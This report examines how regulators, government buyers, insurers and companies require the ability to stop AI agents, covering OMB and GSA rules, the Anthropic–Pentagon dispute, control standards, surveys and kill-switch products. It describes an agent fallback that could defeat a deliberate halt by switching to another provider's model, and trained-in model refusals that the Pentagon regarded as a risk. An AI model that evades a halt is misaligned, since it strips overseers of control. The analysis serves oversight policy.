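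NIST may issue guidance specifically for ordinary malfunctions. In November it published a report on a May workshop that more than 400 people attended. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says the agency's plans include updating its general guide to incident response and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part of the updated guide might cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Workshop participants warned that agents could fail faster than people can respond, which supports using automatic triggers such as the count of blank scores. NIST's plans have no deadlines, and the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would require NIST to produce standards, hasn't passed.

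### Does the framework need thresholds and enforcement?

Critics can argue that, because the NIST framework is voluntary, a software firm could claim to follow it, adopt a dozen of the 72 subcategories and sell an agent that nobody can stop, without facing an inspection or a fine. Even a firm that adopted MANAGE 2.4 in good faith could decide that taking two days to halt an agent was acceptable.

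Supporters of the NIST framework usually defend its lack of a fixed stopping time by saying that companies adopt the framework because it is flexible. NIST designed it for organisations of every size and sector, and a single stopping time would suit few of them. Ten minutes may be fine for a recruitment agent that holds its letters for a day before sending them, but far too long for an agent that trades shares. A fixed limit could also discourage small firms from using the framework, which would leave them without its advice on backups and evidence.

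The reply is a good argument against a universal threshold, but not against requiring organisations to choose and publish their own. NIST already recommends decision thresholds for deactivating a system. It could also recommend that every organisation state a maximum stopping time, test it on a set schedule and give customers the result. The trading firm could set its maximum at one second and the retailer at ten minutes.

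Adoption is also weak evidence that the flexible approach works. Users may follow as few of the framework's suggestions as they like, so the number of companies that say they use it doesn't measure how many can halt an agent. A count of companies that have recently tested their ability to do so would be far more informative.

Enforcement is harder to add because it would turn the framework into a regulation, and NIST has no general power to regulate private companies. Buyers can enforce requirements by contract. The retailer could attach the sample record to its contract, set a ten-minute limit, reserve the right to repeat the test every quarter, and withhold payment if the agent fails.

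## What government buyers require

A government agency is better placed than the retailer to insist on such terms. The US federal government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), and a small supplier can rarely negotiate the government's standard clauses.

Suppose a federal agency buys the recruitment agent to screen applicants for clerical jobs. White House policy determines when the agency must stop using it, and since October 2026 a standard contract clause has allowed agencies to suspend such products at any time. Neither the policy nor the clause specifies how quickly the agent must halt.

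### When a federal agency must switch AI off

The policy is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House. The memorandum's strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as people's rights, safety or access to employment.

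The recruitment agent would normally qualify as high-impact. Having a recruiter approve each rejection wouldn't necessarily change that, because OMB says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But if the recruiter read every application herself and gave the score little weight, the agency could argue that the score was not a principal basis for the decision.

For high-impact AI, an agency must follow seven minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment and continued monitoring. Another is human oversight and intervention suited to the use. Where practicable, the AI must also have "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm".

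A fail-safe need not involve a person. OMB gives the example of an AI safety mechanism that must act immediately and would be defeated by waiting for human approval. In the recruitment agent, a conventional program could hold all outgoing letters after counting 20 blank scores in an hour. But the requirement applies only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices", so an agency can sometimes omit the fail-safe.

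If a high-impact use doesn't comply with the minimum practices, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The rule covers only the AI functionality, so the agency could switch off the scoring and the letters and keep its personnel database running. OMB doesn't define "safely", and the EU doesn't define "safe state" either.

An agency's duty to discontinue an AI system depends on compliance rather than harm. An agency that never completed an impact assessment must stop using an agent even if it ranks applicants well. For an agent that malfunctions, OMB requires a plan to discontinue use when performance falls below an appropriate level, and the agency must stop using the system if it can't properly reduce the risk. The agency decides what level is appropriate and how long to wait before stopping.

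Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies them, although the practices still apply where practicable. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must tell OMB within 30 days of granting a waiver, review the waiver every year and publish a summary.

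Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the minimum practices, and they had to be ready to show OMB the evidence. The rules on those practices don't require an agency to announce that it has switched a system off, so outsiders may be unable to distinguish an agency that quietly discontinued a faulty agent from one that never had one. The published waivers are easier to check, but they show which rules an agency set aside, not which systems it stopped.

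Rejected applicants can't enforce the memorandum, because it creates no rights for the public. Enforcement depends on OMB and the agency's own officials, including an independent reviewer who checks the impact assessment.

The Biden and Trump administrations both required agencies to have minimum risk practices in place before using AI, so a supplier has some reason to expect the requirement to last. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both administrations' memoranda to the same decade of work by civil society, industry and academics.

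### From agency duties to contract terms

M-25-21 binds the agency, but the agency may need its software supplier's help to comply. If an agency cannot access a supplier's code or model, OMB tells it to test in other ways, such as sending queries to the service and observing the results. The agency could test the stop function the same way, using dummy rejections, if its contract allows.

OMB issued a companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, on the same day. It tells agencies to write the high-impact practices into their contracts. It also calls for notice before a supplier adds new AI features, and for terms that let an agency move its data and models to another supplier.

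Those terms on moving to another supplier also affect an agency's willingness to stop a system. An agency that depends on one product for all its hiring may hesitate to halt it, even if the stop button works. It loses much less by stopping if it can export pending job applications in a common format and give them to another system or to human reviewers.

In December 2025 OMB issued memo M-26-04, which implements an order against AI with "ideological biases or social agendas". According to Crowell & Moring, the memo requires suppliers of language models to give agencies information about how they build, train and modify those models. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies. The recruitment agent's supplier would therefore have to document its model's truthfulness and neutrality, but could satisfy both principles without a stop control.

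### Weapons that operators can deactivate

M-25-21 doesn't apply to AI in national security systems. For those, OMB refers agencies to other policies, including Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Trained operators must also have clear procedures to activate and deactivate a system's functions.

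The directive also covers what a weapon should do without an order. An autonomous weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon on a drone that loses its communications link must not select new targets by itself.

This comes closer to defining a safe state than anything in the civilian rules. If it applied to the recruitment agent, the agent could reject people only within the batch the recruiter had assigned, and would hold every letter if it lost contact with her. Both safeguards would work without anyone having to notice a fault and press a button.

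The department's AI principles, adopted in 2020, apply to more than weapons. Under the "governable" principle, its engineers must build in "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This applies even if the behaviour has caused no damage, so the military should be able to switch off a planning tool that starts contacting outside servers.

The directive also requires realistic testing before the military uses a weapon, and most fully autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials. At least as written, these verification requirements are stronger than those for civilian AI. But they may not apply to a language model that summarises intelligence reports, because it isn't a weapon.

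### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The department's most public dispute over control of an AI system concerned Anthropic's language model, Claude. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The company refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use".

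On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Claude's continued use in the Defense Department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. The department then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work.

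The government argued that Anthropic might switch its model off. In a court filing quoted by TechYes (2026), the department alleged that the company could "attempt to disable its technology or preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during combat. At a hearing in March, a government lawyer said that trust had deteriorated during the negotiations and that Anthropic might manipulate future software updates to interfere with military operations. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that Judge Rita Lin wondered why questioning how things work would suggest that a company might "build in a kill switch".

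Anthropic denied having such a switch. Circlo reports that, according to the company, the Pentagon can evaluate any model before deploying it, and Anthropic can't remotely disable the model, change how it works or monitor its military use.

Part of the disagreement was about different kinds of control. A supplier could use a remote switch to cut off a model during an operation. It could also change the model's behaviour through an update, but a customer that tests each version can refuse a bad one, though it must then keep using an older model. A restriction trained into the model works without a connection to the supplier because it is already in the customer's copy. Anthropic acknowledged that it trains such restrictions into Claude.

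Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In California, Lin issued a preliminary injunction in March, writing that the government's stated reasons appeared to be a pretext for unlawful retaliation, according to Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026). She also found that the department had ignored required safeguards, including a duty to consider less intrusive measures, according to her opinion as reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. She observed that the department could simply stop using Claude, according to Circlo.

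On 27 August Lin set aside the designation under the statute before her. That statute defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". In her view, this didn't describe a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model".

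The federal appeals court in Washington was considering the other statute, which covers risks from "any person". It had earlier refused to suspend the ban while the case was pending. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that the judges saw Anthropic's potential losses as mainly financial and gave weight to military procurement during an active conflict.

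On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude amounted to manipulating the product's design and operation. It also held that the law doesn't require a bad motive and that the issue was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear further changes that would stop Claude from doing work the department considered authorised.

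Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She didn't think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk. A Pentagon spokesman said the ruling completely validated the department's position. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review. The ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from buying Anthropic's products.

The case for the department is about reliability, since a commander who loses a tool during an operation suffers the same loss whether the supplier acted out of malice or principle. The case for Anthropic is that it disclosed its limits, so a customer that finds them unacceptable can buy another product. Under either argument, the department could end its own contract. The judges disagreed on the harder question of whether a disclosed restriction also justifies excluding the supplier from other companies'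 defence work.

The majority's reasoning could apply to more than refusals. A supplier's software might automatically pause an agent that behaves oddly, without the department having agreed to the pause. That function also changes how the product operates, and a good motive wouldn't necessarily protect the supplier. A supplier to the Pentagon would be wise to put every automatic halt in the contract and let the customer control the settings.

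### The GSA clause

In civilian purchasing, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies buy through, released a draft AI clause on 6 March 2026, three days after Hegseth's formal decision. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes the draft as following the government's break with Anthropic.

That first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required a contractor to provide "a means for the Government to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". The government would have been able to suspend the system "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", but the supplier would have had to grant an irrevocable licence for any lawful government purpose during the contract. The supplier's system "must not refuse to produce data outputs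 or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

The ban on refusals could have interfered with safe halts. If the software firm's agent paused itself after a run of blank scores, a government customer might have called the pause a refusal under the firm's policy. The draft also said that the ban did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, so it was unclear what a supplier had to do about a refusal trained into the model. That kind of restriction was central to the Anthropic case.

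The draft also gave agencies some protection against losing a model. A contractor would have had to make reasonable efforts to provide access to a major successor for 30 days before discontinuing or replacing the current one, or 15 days for a minor version. This would have helped an agency when its supplier retired a model on schedule, but not when access ended suddenly.

GSA narrowed the clause in June after industry criticism. It limited the clause to large language models, restricted the licence to the work in the contract and removed the ban on refusals, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents suppliers, replied that the revised text still departed from common commercial practice.

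GSA issued the current version of the clause on 28 September as a deviation from its regulations, which let GSA use it before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October and applies to new GSA solicitations for products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts. The clause would cover the recruitment agent if an agency bought it through GSA, because a language model reads the applications and writes the letters.

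The oversight duty is weaker than in the March draft. The product must provide "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight, intervention and traceability for the contracted use, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. A supplier could argue that a support desk open only on weekdays is commercially reasonable for a recruitment tool. An agency that runs the tool at weekends should specify weekend cover in its order.

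The June draft tied the government's right to suspend use to performance issues, but the final clause allows suspension "at any time", as quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The agency can therefore halt an agent before investigating, without having to show that it performed badly.

A right to suspend use does not guarantee a technical stop, though. The agency could tell its staff to stop using the recruitment agent at 10am, and the software firm's program could still send the 50 queued letters. To halt the program, the agency needs the "intervention" part of the clause, which sets no time limit.

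The most useful requirement for a safe state is probably the summary of the agent's work. A product that uses agentic steps must provide a summary of the steps it records, both in its interface, if it has one, and in an audit trail that other software can read. After a halt, the agency could use this summary to find out which applicants had received rejections. But the duty covers only recorded steps, so if the program doesn't log its queue, the summary won't show which letters were waiting to be sent.

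The main contractor remains responsible for the model even if another company controls it. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) advises contractors to obtain matching information rights from their suppliers. It also explains that a contractor can use a subcontractor's own attestations and existing audit or certification papers to show that it has vetted the subcontractor. The software firm could therefore satisfy this part of the clause with a letter from the AI developer, without testing whether unfinished requests end when the agent stops.

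Under the clause, the government may run its own automated assessments of a model's truthfulness, bias, safety and other matters. These assessments usually send the model questions and score its answers, so they wouldn't reveal a broken stop button unless the agency designed a test for it. The clause doesn't require such a test.

If the agency ends a contract because of the supplier's failure, the supplier may have to pay decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the affected order. On a $400,000 order for the recruitment agent, that is at most $100,000. The clause also overrides the supplier's commercial terms where they conflict, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The software firm therefore couldn't rely on a standard term requiring customers to give 30 days' notice before suspending the service.

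### Model clauses in the EU and guidance elsewhere

The EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI are more explicit about stopping an AI system. Public procurement specialists updated them in 2025, with European Commission support, to match the AI Act. Public bodies can attach the clauses to their main contracts but are not required to.

The human oversight clause for high-risk systems largely restates Article 14, including the stop button requirement, as a promise from the supplier to the buyer. The supplier must take the necessary measures before delivery, which may include training the public body's staff. The software firm could therefore have to teach the recruiter how to use the stop button, whereas the Act makes the deployer responsible for her competence.

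A city council could use the clauses before Article 14 applies. It could also include the same promise of a stop function in a contract for an AI purchasing agent, which the Act doesn't treat as high-risk. The clauses provide for audits, so the council could check that the stop function works instead of relying on the supplier's self-assessment.

The clauses leave matters such as payment, acceptance and liability to the main contract. If the council doesn't include a remedy there, it may have a clear right to a stop button but be unsure what happens if the button fails. The model text also follows Article 14 in setting no time limit for stopping the system, so the council would have to add one.

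Singapore, the UK and Australia rely more on guidance. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It is meant for organisations generally, not only public bodies. It recommends limiting an agent's access to tools, requiring human approval at important points (such as before irreversible actions), and planning how to take a malfunctioning agent offline.

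Singapore's approval points would help most with the recruitment agent. If the recruiter had to approve each batch of rejections, she could notice before any letters went out that every scanned CV had the same blank score. The risk is that she would approve the batches without reading them.

The UK government's AI Playbook, published in 2025 for civil servants, includes "meaningful human control" among its ten principles. Under the Playbook, departments should monitor how a system behaves, have people validate high-risk decisions and plan how to intervene. Like the NIST framework, it leaves the method and response time to the organisation.

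Australia's 2025 technical standard for government AI covers the phases of a system's life from design to decommissioning. Preparing for decommissioning also helps in an emergency, because an agency that already knows which passwords the system holds and where its records are can halt it faster.

### Who may stop, and who must prove it

| Text | Who may stop the system | Who must show that the stop works | Consequence of failure |
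|---|---|---|---|
| OMB M-25-21 | The agency | The agency, through its own testing and monitoring | The agency must discontinue a non-compliant use unless it has a waiver |
| GSA clause | The agency, at any time | The contractor supplies the means of intervention, and the agency may run assessments | Suspension or termination, with decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the order |
| Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's AI principles | Commanders and trained operators | The military and its contractors, through testing before use | A weapon may fail its review and not enter service |
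| EU model clauses | Staff whom the public body assigns | The supplier, subject to audit | Whatever remedy the main contract provides |
| Guidance in Singapore, the UK and Australia | People whom the organisation assigns | The organisation using the system | No penalty in the guidance itself |

In every row of the table, the person who may stop the system works for the customer. The rows differ more on who must provide proof. The EU model clauses leave most of this to the supplier, while OMB leaves it to the agency, which may know much less than the supplier about how the product stops.

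### Which switch public buyers want

In these texts, public buyers consistently want their own staff to be able to interrupt an AI system. The evidence that they also want protection against a supplier interrupting it is strong in the United States, though not uniform, and thinner elsewhere.

The Pentagon is the clearest example of a government buyer that wants to be able to shut off an AI system but doesn't want the vendor to have that ability. Its AI principles require the ability to deactivate a system, and in court it treated the same ability in Anthropic's hands as a threat.

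GSA, a civilian buyer, gave up some protection in successive drafts to keep suppliers interested. In March it wanted an irrevocable licence and a ban on refusals based on suppliers' policies. By June it had dropped the ban, which left suppliers with more control, and by September it had strengthened its own right to suspend.

A supplier-held switch can sometimes help the buyer. If the recruitment agent began sending rejections at 2am on a Sunday, the software firm might be the only party awake and able to stop it. A supplier that sells to both an EU authority and the Pentagon could also have a legal reason to keep a remote switch in the EU system, since the AI Act may require it to disable a faulty system. It could have a commercial reason to remove the switch from the Pentagon's.

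The contract could reconcile the two by limiting how the supplier uses its switch. The supplier might keep the power to pause the agent but have to notify the agency immediately, hand over a list of open cases and, unless the law forbids it, restore the service when an authorised official asks. For a military system, the buyer might instead hold the only working credentials. Neither arrangement would protect the buyer from a government order to the supplier, such as the export-control directive of June 2026, so an agency that can't tolerate an interruption also needs a backup.

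The GSA clause is already a procurement condition for suppliers, because a company that won't accept it can't expect to win a contract that contains it. The clause requires every bidder to provide some means of intervention, but it gives no advantage to a bidder whose agent stops within a minute and lists its unfinished work. An agency that wants those features has to specify them in its own order and test them before paying.

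## What company buyers require

A retailer that buys the recruitment agent has no standard clause like the GSA's to put in its contract. It might send the software firm a security questionnaire, ask for a certificate or accept the firm's terms. Companies rarely publish these contracts, so most of the evidence about their demands is indirect and comes from questionnaires, insurance terms, surveys and product documents. A questionnaire, for example, can show that buyers ask about a stop control, but not that they reject suppliers that lack one.

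### Questionnaires and control lists

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a questionnaire that companies can send to AI suppliers. It accompanies the AI Controls Matrix, a list of security and governance measures. The June 2026 version has 247 control objectives and 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026).

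None of the control titles in Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, which covers an earlier version of the matrix, mentions stopping, pausing or disabling an agent. One title covers wiping a device remotely, and the group on business continuity has eleven titles.

The closest titles are "Human supervision", "Agent Access Restriction" and "User Access Changes and Revocation". A stop control could fall under any of them, but suppliers can interpret them narrowly. The software firm might claim that its agent is under human supervision because the recruiter can read the scores, even if she can't stop the agent. A retailer that uses the questionnaire should therefore add its own question, such as how many emails can still go out after someone presses stop.

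CSA has also launched a Catastrophic Risk Annex to the matrix, covering loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behaviour. Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* reports that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder of AI safety work, supported the annex. The annex may lead more companies to ask about stopping agents, but Coefficient Giving's support does not show that customers were already asking.

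Suppliers' answers to the questionnaire are usually their own declarations. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* describes the questionnaire as a guide for self-assessment or for evaluating an outside vendor, and suppliers can submit their answers to a CSA registry. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advises buyers to read the supplier's audit reports, look for gaps that affect their own use and request evidence of AI-specific controls. The matrix also calls for an independent assessment at least once a year. The retailer could ask the software firm to have its assessor test the stop during that assessment, so that the retailer doesn't have to rely on the firm's declaration.

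Some other lists are more explicit. *AAT-29.13—Agent Kill Switch / User Control*, in the control catalogue myctrl.tools, calls for mechanisms that let authorised people "immediately halt or disable AI agent activity". HITRUST, an organisation that certifies information security, has an item on whether operators can intervene in actions that an AI model initiates, such as sending emails and modifying records, both of which the recruitment agent does. HITRUST's procedures for assessors include examining the company's policies. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, a review of policies can't show whether the stop works.

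### AIUC-1 and the missing stop test

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents, also publishes a standard for them called AIUC-1. A supplier can seek certification and show the certificate to customers. AIUC-1 covers the agents themselves, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI.

The January 2026 version of LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls. The relevant one, C009, requires "human intervention capabilities to address harmful or erroneous AI outputs promptly". Open Cybersecurity's *Safety*, a Brazilian guide, summarises this as pause, stop and redirect controls for the end user. That reading is sensible, but the standard's wording is looser. The software firm could argue that a form for reporting wrong rejections, which its staff check every morning, is a human intervention capability. The word "promptly"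 also doesn't set a specific response time.

AIUC-1 is much stricter about testing other risks. At least every three months, outside testers must check for harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, hallucinations and unsafe tool calls (requests by the agent to use other software). LatticeFlow AI's list has no such test for C009. A certificate could therefore be based on repeated independent tests of what the agent writes and does, but on much weaker evidence that anyone can stop it.

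A buyer could partly close this gap through the test of tool calls, which covers unauthorised actions. An email sent after the recruiter presses stop is arguably unauthorised, so the retailer could ask the tester to stop the agent halfway through a batch and count the emails that still go out.

AIUC has proposed a stronger requirement for banks and other financial firms in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its reply to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The reply recommends that staff be able to pause an agent, revoke its access or move it to a safe state, and that firms test whether this works. AIUC has a commercial interest in more testing, but its proposal is sound and would improve C009.

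The same reply suggests measuring how long a firm needs to detect, contain, reverse or reconcile an agent's errors. A buyer would learn more from these times than from whether the product has a stop button. In the recruitment example, the errors were detected after 600 wrong scores and 200 emails. Containment would be complete when no more letters could be sent, and reconciliation when the retailer had accounted for every applicant.

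### Insurance

Insurers could make a stop control a market requirement without any new law, by refusing to cover agents that lack one or charging more to cover them. In the staffing company example, a working stop saves an average of €400,000 a year at a 5% risk of failure. An insurer that covered the whole loss could take up to that amount off the annual premium. A discount of that size would more than cover the stop's €150,000 cost.

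Insurance covers only the losses for which a company is liable. Where applicants bear most of the harm and can't recover compensation, even the largest premium discount an insurer could justify wouldn't cover the cost of being able to interrupt the AI system.

There is little public evidence that insurers price stop controls in this way. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These exclusions depend on whether generative AI was involved in the loss, so a supplier can lose cover even if it has an excellent stop control. They also have limited relevance to the recruitment agent, because US companies normally insure against claims by job applicants under a separate employment policy.

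AIUC links insurance to a stop most closely, because it both insures agents and publishes a standard that includes C009. But a control in the standard is not necessarily a condition of the policy. If it were, the insurer could reject a claim because the stop had failed or because the retailer had never tested it. That would give both the software firm and the retailer a reason to keep the stop working after the sale, which last year's certificate does not.

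Other policies cover the opposite risk. According to an article on Mondaq, some insurance, often linked to cyber cover, pays for business interruption when IT systems fail. The retailer might use it to recover some of its costs if hiring stopped, but it wouldn't need its own stop control to buy it.

### Surveys

Kiteworks, a company that sells data security software, published the most relevant survey in July 2026. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that 79% of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed worked for organisations without a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

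Because the question is about tested controls, a company with a stop button it has never tried counts toward the 79%, as does a company with no button. The figure is a reasonable measure of readiness, but it doesn't show how many companies have no stop button. It also overstates the danger if it includes companies that don't run any agents.

Kiteworks concluded that the "kill switch" gap was widening. To support this, ITPro gives a comparison with Kiteworks' own forecast of 60%, not with an earlier survey. The forecast was too optimistic, but companies' ability to stop agents could still have improved over the year.

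Random sampling error would be about four percentage points for a survey of this size. The larger uncertainties are how Kiteworks found its respondents and whether people in security roles know about every control in their business. Kiteworks also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells products to companies worried about controlling their data.

Even if the 79% figure is accurate, it is weak evidence of demand. Companies may lack a tested stop because they don't value one, because suppliers don't offer one, or because their own staff haven't arranged a test. ITPro does not report how many organisations require their suppliers to provide a stop.

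Surveys of AI use don't answer this question either. Staufer and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI but doesn't sell shutdown software, in which 62% of 1,993 respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. This shows that stop controls have many potential buyers, but a company experimenting with an agent may have no plans to let it email applicants unsupervised. Researchers would learn more by asking purchasing managers whether they had rejected an agent in the past year, and why, without first mentioning a kill switch.

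### What suppliers offer

The AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, provides better evidence about the products. It records what suppliers had publicly disclosed by the end of 2025.

| Feature described in public documents | Number of agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| At least one compliance standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | 25 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed record of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
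| Choice of models from different providers | 9 |
| Live "watch mode" for critical actions | 5 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |

Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n can also run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. Three of these are enterprise platforms. Some enterprise platforms only let a customer stop all its agents at once or withdraw a deployed agent altogether. If the retailer also used such a platform to answer customers' questions, stopping the faulty recruitment agent could shut down customer service too.

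A missing description doesn't prove that the control is missing, because Staufer and colleagues used public information and didn't test how the agents behave. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. For the 20 agents with a documented stop, nobody checked whether a halt leaves unfinished work behind.

Many of the products are chat applications, whose users have an everyday reason to interrupt a long or mistaken answer, so the figure of 20 is not evidence that companies demanded stops for safety. The number of agents with compliance standards may be better evidence of what business customers want, since they commonly ask for certificates. A supplier choosing between another certificate and a better stop may find the certificate easier to sell.

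Users also need to know when something is wrong. For 12 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. A recruiter using one of these products might not see the run of blank scores.

Two companies could buy the same AI product and end up with very different control over it, depending on their settings. When a customer creates an agent in HubSpot Breeze, its actions require human approval by default. But customers can also set up agents that start automatically and work in the background without approval.

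Some security firms now market the ability to stop AI agents as a separate product. JetStream Security's *The JetStream AI Kill Switch* (2026) advertises a control that disables a single agent within seconds by removing the permission it needs to act. PointGuard AI's *Implement Agent Kill Switches* promotes a similar service that works on one agent or a group and lets a company define in advance who may use it. Both firms have an interest in describing existing controls as inadequate, but JetStream's main complaint, that most companies can't stop just one agent, matches what Staufer and colleagues found on some enterprise platforms.

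These brochures show that suppliers expect companies to pay for the ability to stop an agent, but not how many companies have paid. They also don't establish a typical price, because a platform may include its own stop in every subscription. The AI Agent Index's findings don't separate included controls from paid administrative features. A buyer comparing two agents should therefore ask whether the stop works in the edition it plans to buy, and whether stopping one agent without stopping the rest requires an extra product.

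An add-on may also stop less than its name suggests. Removing the recruitment agent's permissions would block new emails, but it might not produce a list of the 350 open cases. According to TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch*, there is no overarching design standard for these products. In one of its examples, a kill switch blocks a financial agent until someone restores the last configuration known to work. This restart condition is worth including in a contract.

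### Protection from the supplier's switch

Companies also have reason to demand a promise that their supplier won't cut them off. The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 made this risk obvious. Standard contracts offer little protection against it. The Mondaq article quotes Anthropic's terms, which say that Anthropic may suspend a service if the law prohibits it or if providing it would become materially more expensive. Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses from a suspension, including lost data and profits.

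The cost provision allows suspension for reasons unrelated to safety. The article advises companies that sell AI-based services to consider including suspension rights and liability limits in their contracts with customers. If the software firm follows that advice, the retailer bears the loss, although it may never have seen Anthropic's terms.

A continuity clause can shift some of that loss back. The retailer could ask for notice of any suspension, a refund, a list of open applications and help moving to another product. A contract cannot oblige the software firm to keep supplying a model in breach of a government order, but it can settle who pays for the interruption. Large customers have the best chance of getting such terms. The Mondaq article warns that these terms are hard to negotiate for the cheap, off-the-shelf services that a small employer is likely to buy.

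A fallback model gives more practical protection. Nine agents in the AI Agent Index explicitly let customers choose among models from different providers, while HubSpot Breeze supports only OpenAI's. The Mondaq article also suggests older models, which are often cheaper and, in its view, less likely to prompt a government shutdown. Even if the model is hosted in the customer's own country, the provider may still be able to shut the service down remotely.

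The retailer should test the fallback before it is needed, because a different model might make new errors reading scanned CVs or rank the same applicants differently. AIUC's reply to the Financial Stability Board lists a change of model or model provider among the events that should prompt a targeted reassessment. For the recruitment agent, this could mean running old applications through both models and repeating the stop test with dummy emails.

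A poorly designed fallback could also defeat a stop. If the AI developer notices suspicious activity and suspends the software firm's account, the program may treat the suspension as an ordinary outage, switch to another provider's model and carry on with the same task. The retailer's contract should allow automatic switching during technical outages, to keep the service reliable, but require a person's approval to switch after a deliberate halt.

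Small companies are the most exposed when a supplier switches off an AI system. Darren Guccione, the head of Keeper Security, says in ITPro that large companies generally have more money to invest in a range of models. He recommends that companies list the business processes that depend on AI and the provider behind each one. A small retailer can make such a list without any bargaining power, and may find that its recruiters could handle a week's job applications by hand.

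### Has a missing stop cost a supplier a sale?

The firm Onyx Security claims that security teams tend to refuse a broad rollout of agents they can't stop, or restrict it so much that the agents are no longer useful. If this is correct, a stop control can lead to wider use of a supplier's agents even where no contract mentions one.

Onyx sells software that checks an agent's actions before they take effect, so it profits if buyers believe its claim. The claim is still plausible, because a security manager who approves an agent may be blamed when it goes wrong. But Onyx describes a general tendency and doesn't name a supplier that lost a contract.

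Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio makes a related prediction in ITPro, arguing that uncertainty often holds companies back more than regulation does and that suitable safeguards make them more willing to invest. This too is a supplier's opinion. Barlet also warns that a kill switch could disrupt businesses if used too readily.

None of this evidence shows that a supplier lost a sale because its agent had no stop control. Such losses may well happen without being reported, since companies seldom explain publicly why they rejected a product. But the claim that private buyers already require a stop control rests on advice, stated preferences and suppliers' marketing, none of which requires buyers to give anything up.

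Purchasing records would provide stronger evidence if they showed, for example, that a company scored competing agents on price, accuracy and control, then rejected the cheapest because it couldn't halt an individual task. Sales figures could also help if a supplier offered the same agent with and without an advanced stop, and customers paid more for the version with it. Researchers could also test Onyx's claim without price data by checking whether companies let an agent send more letters unsupervised after they gain a working stop control.

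## Experiments on human intervention

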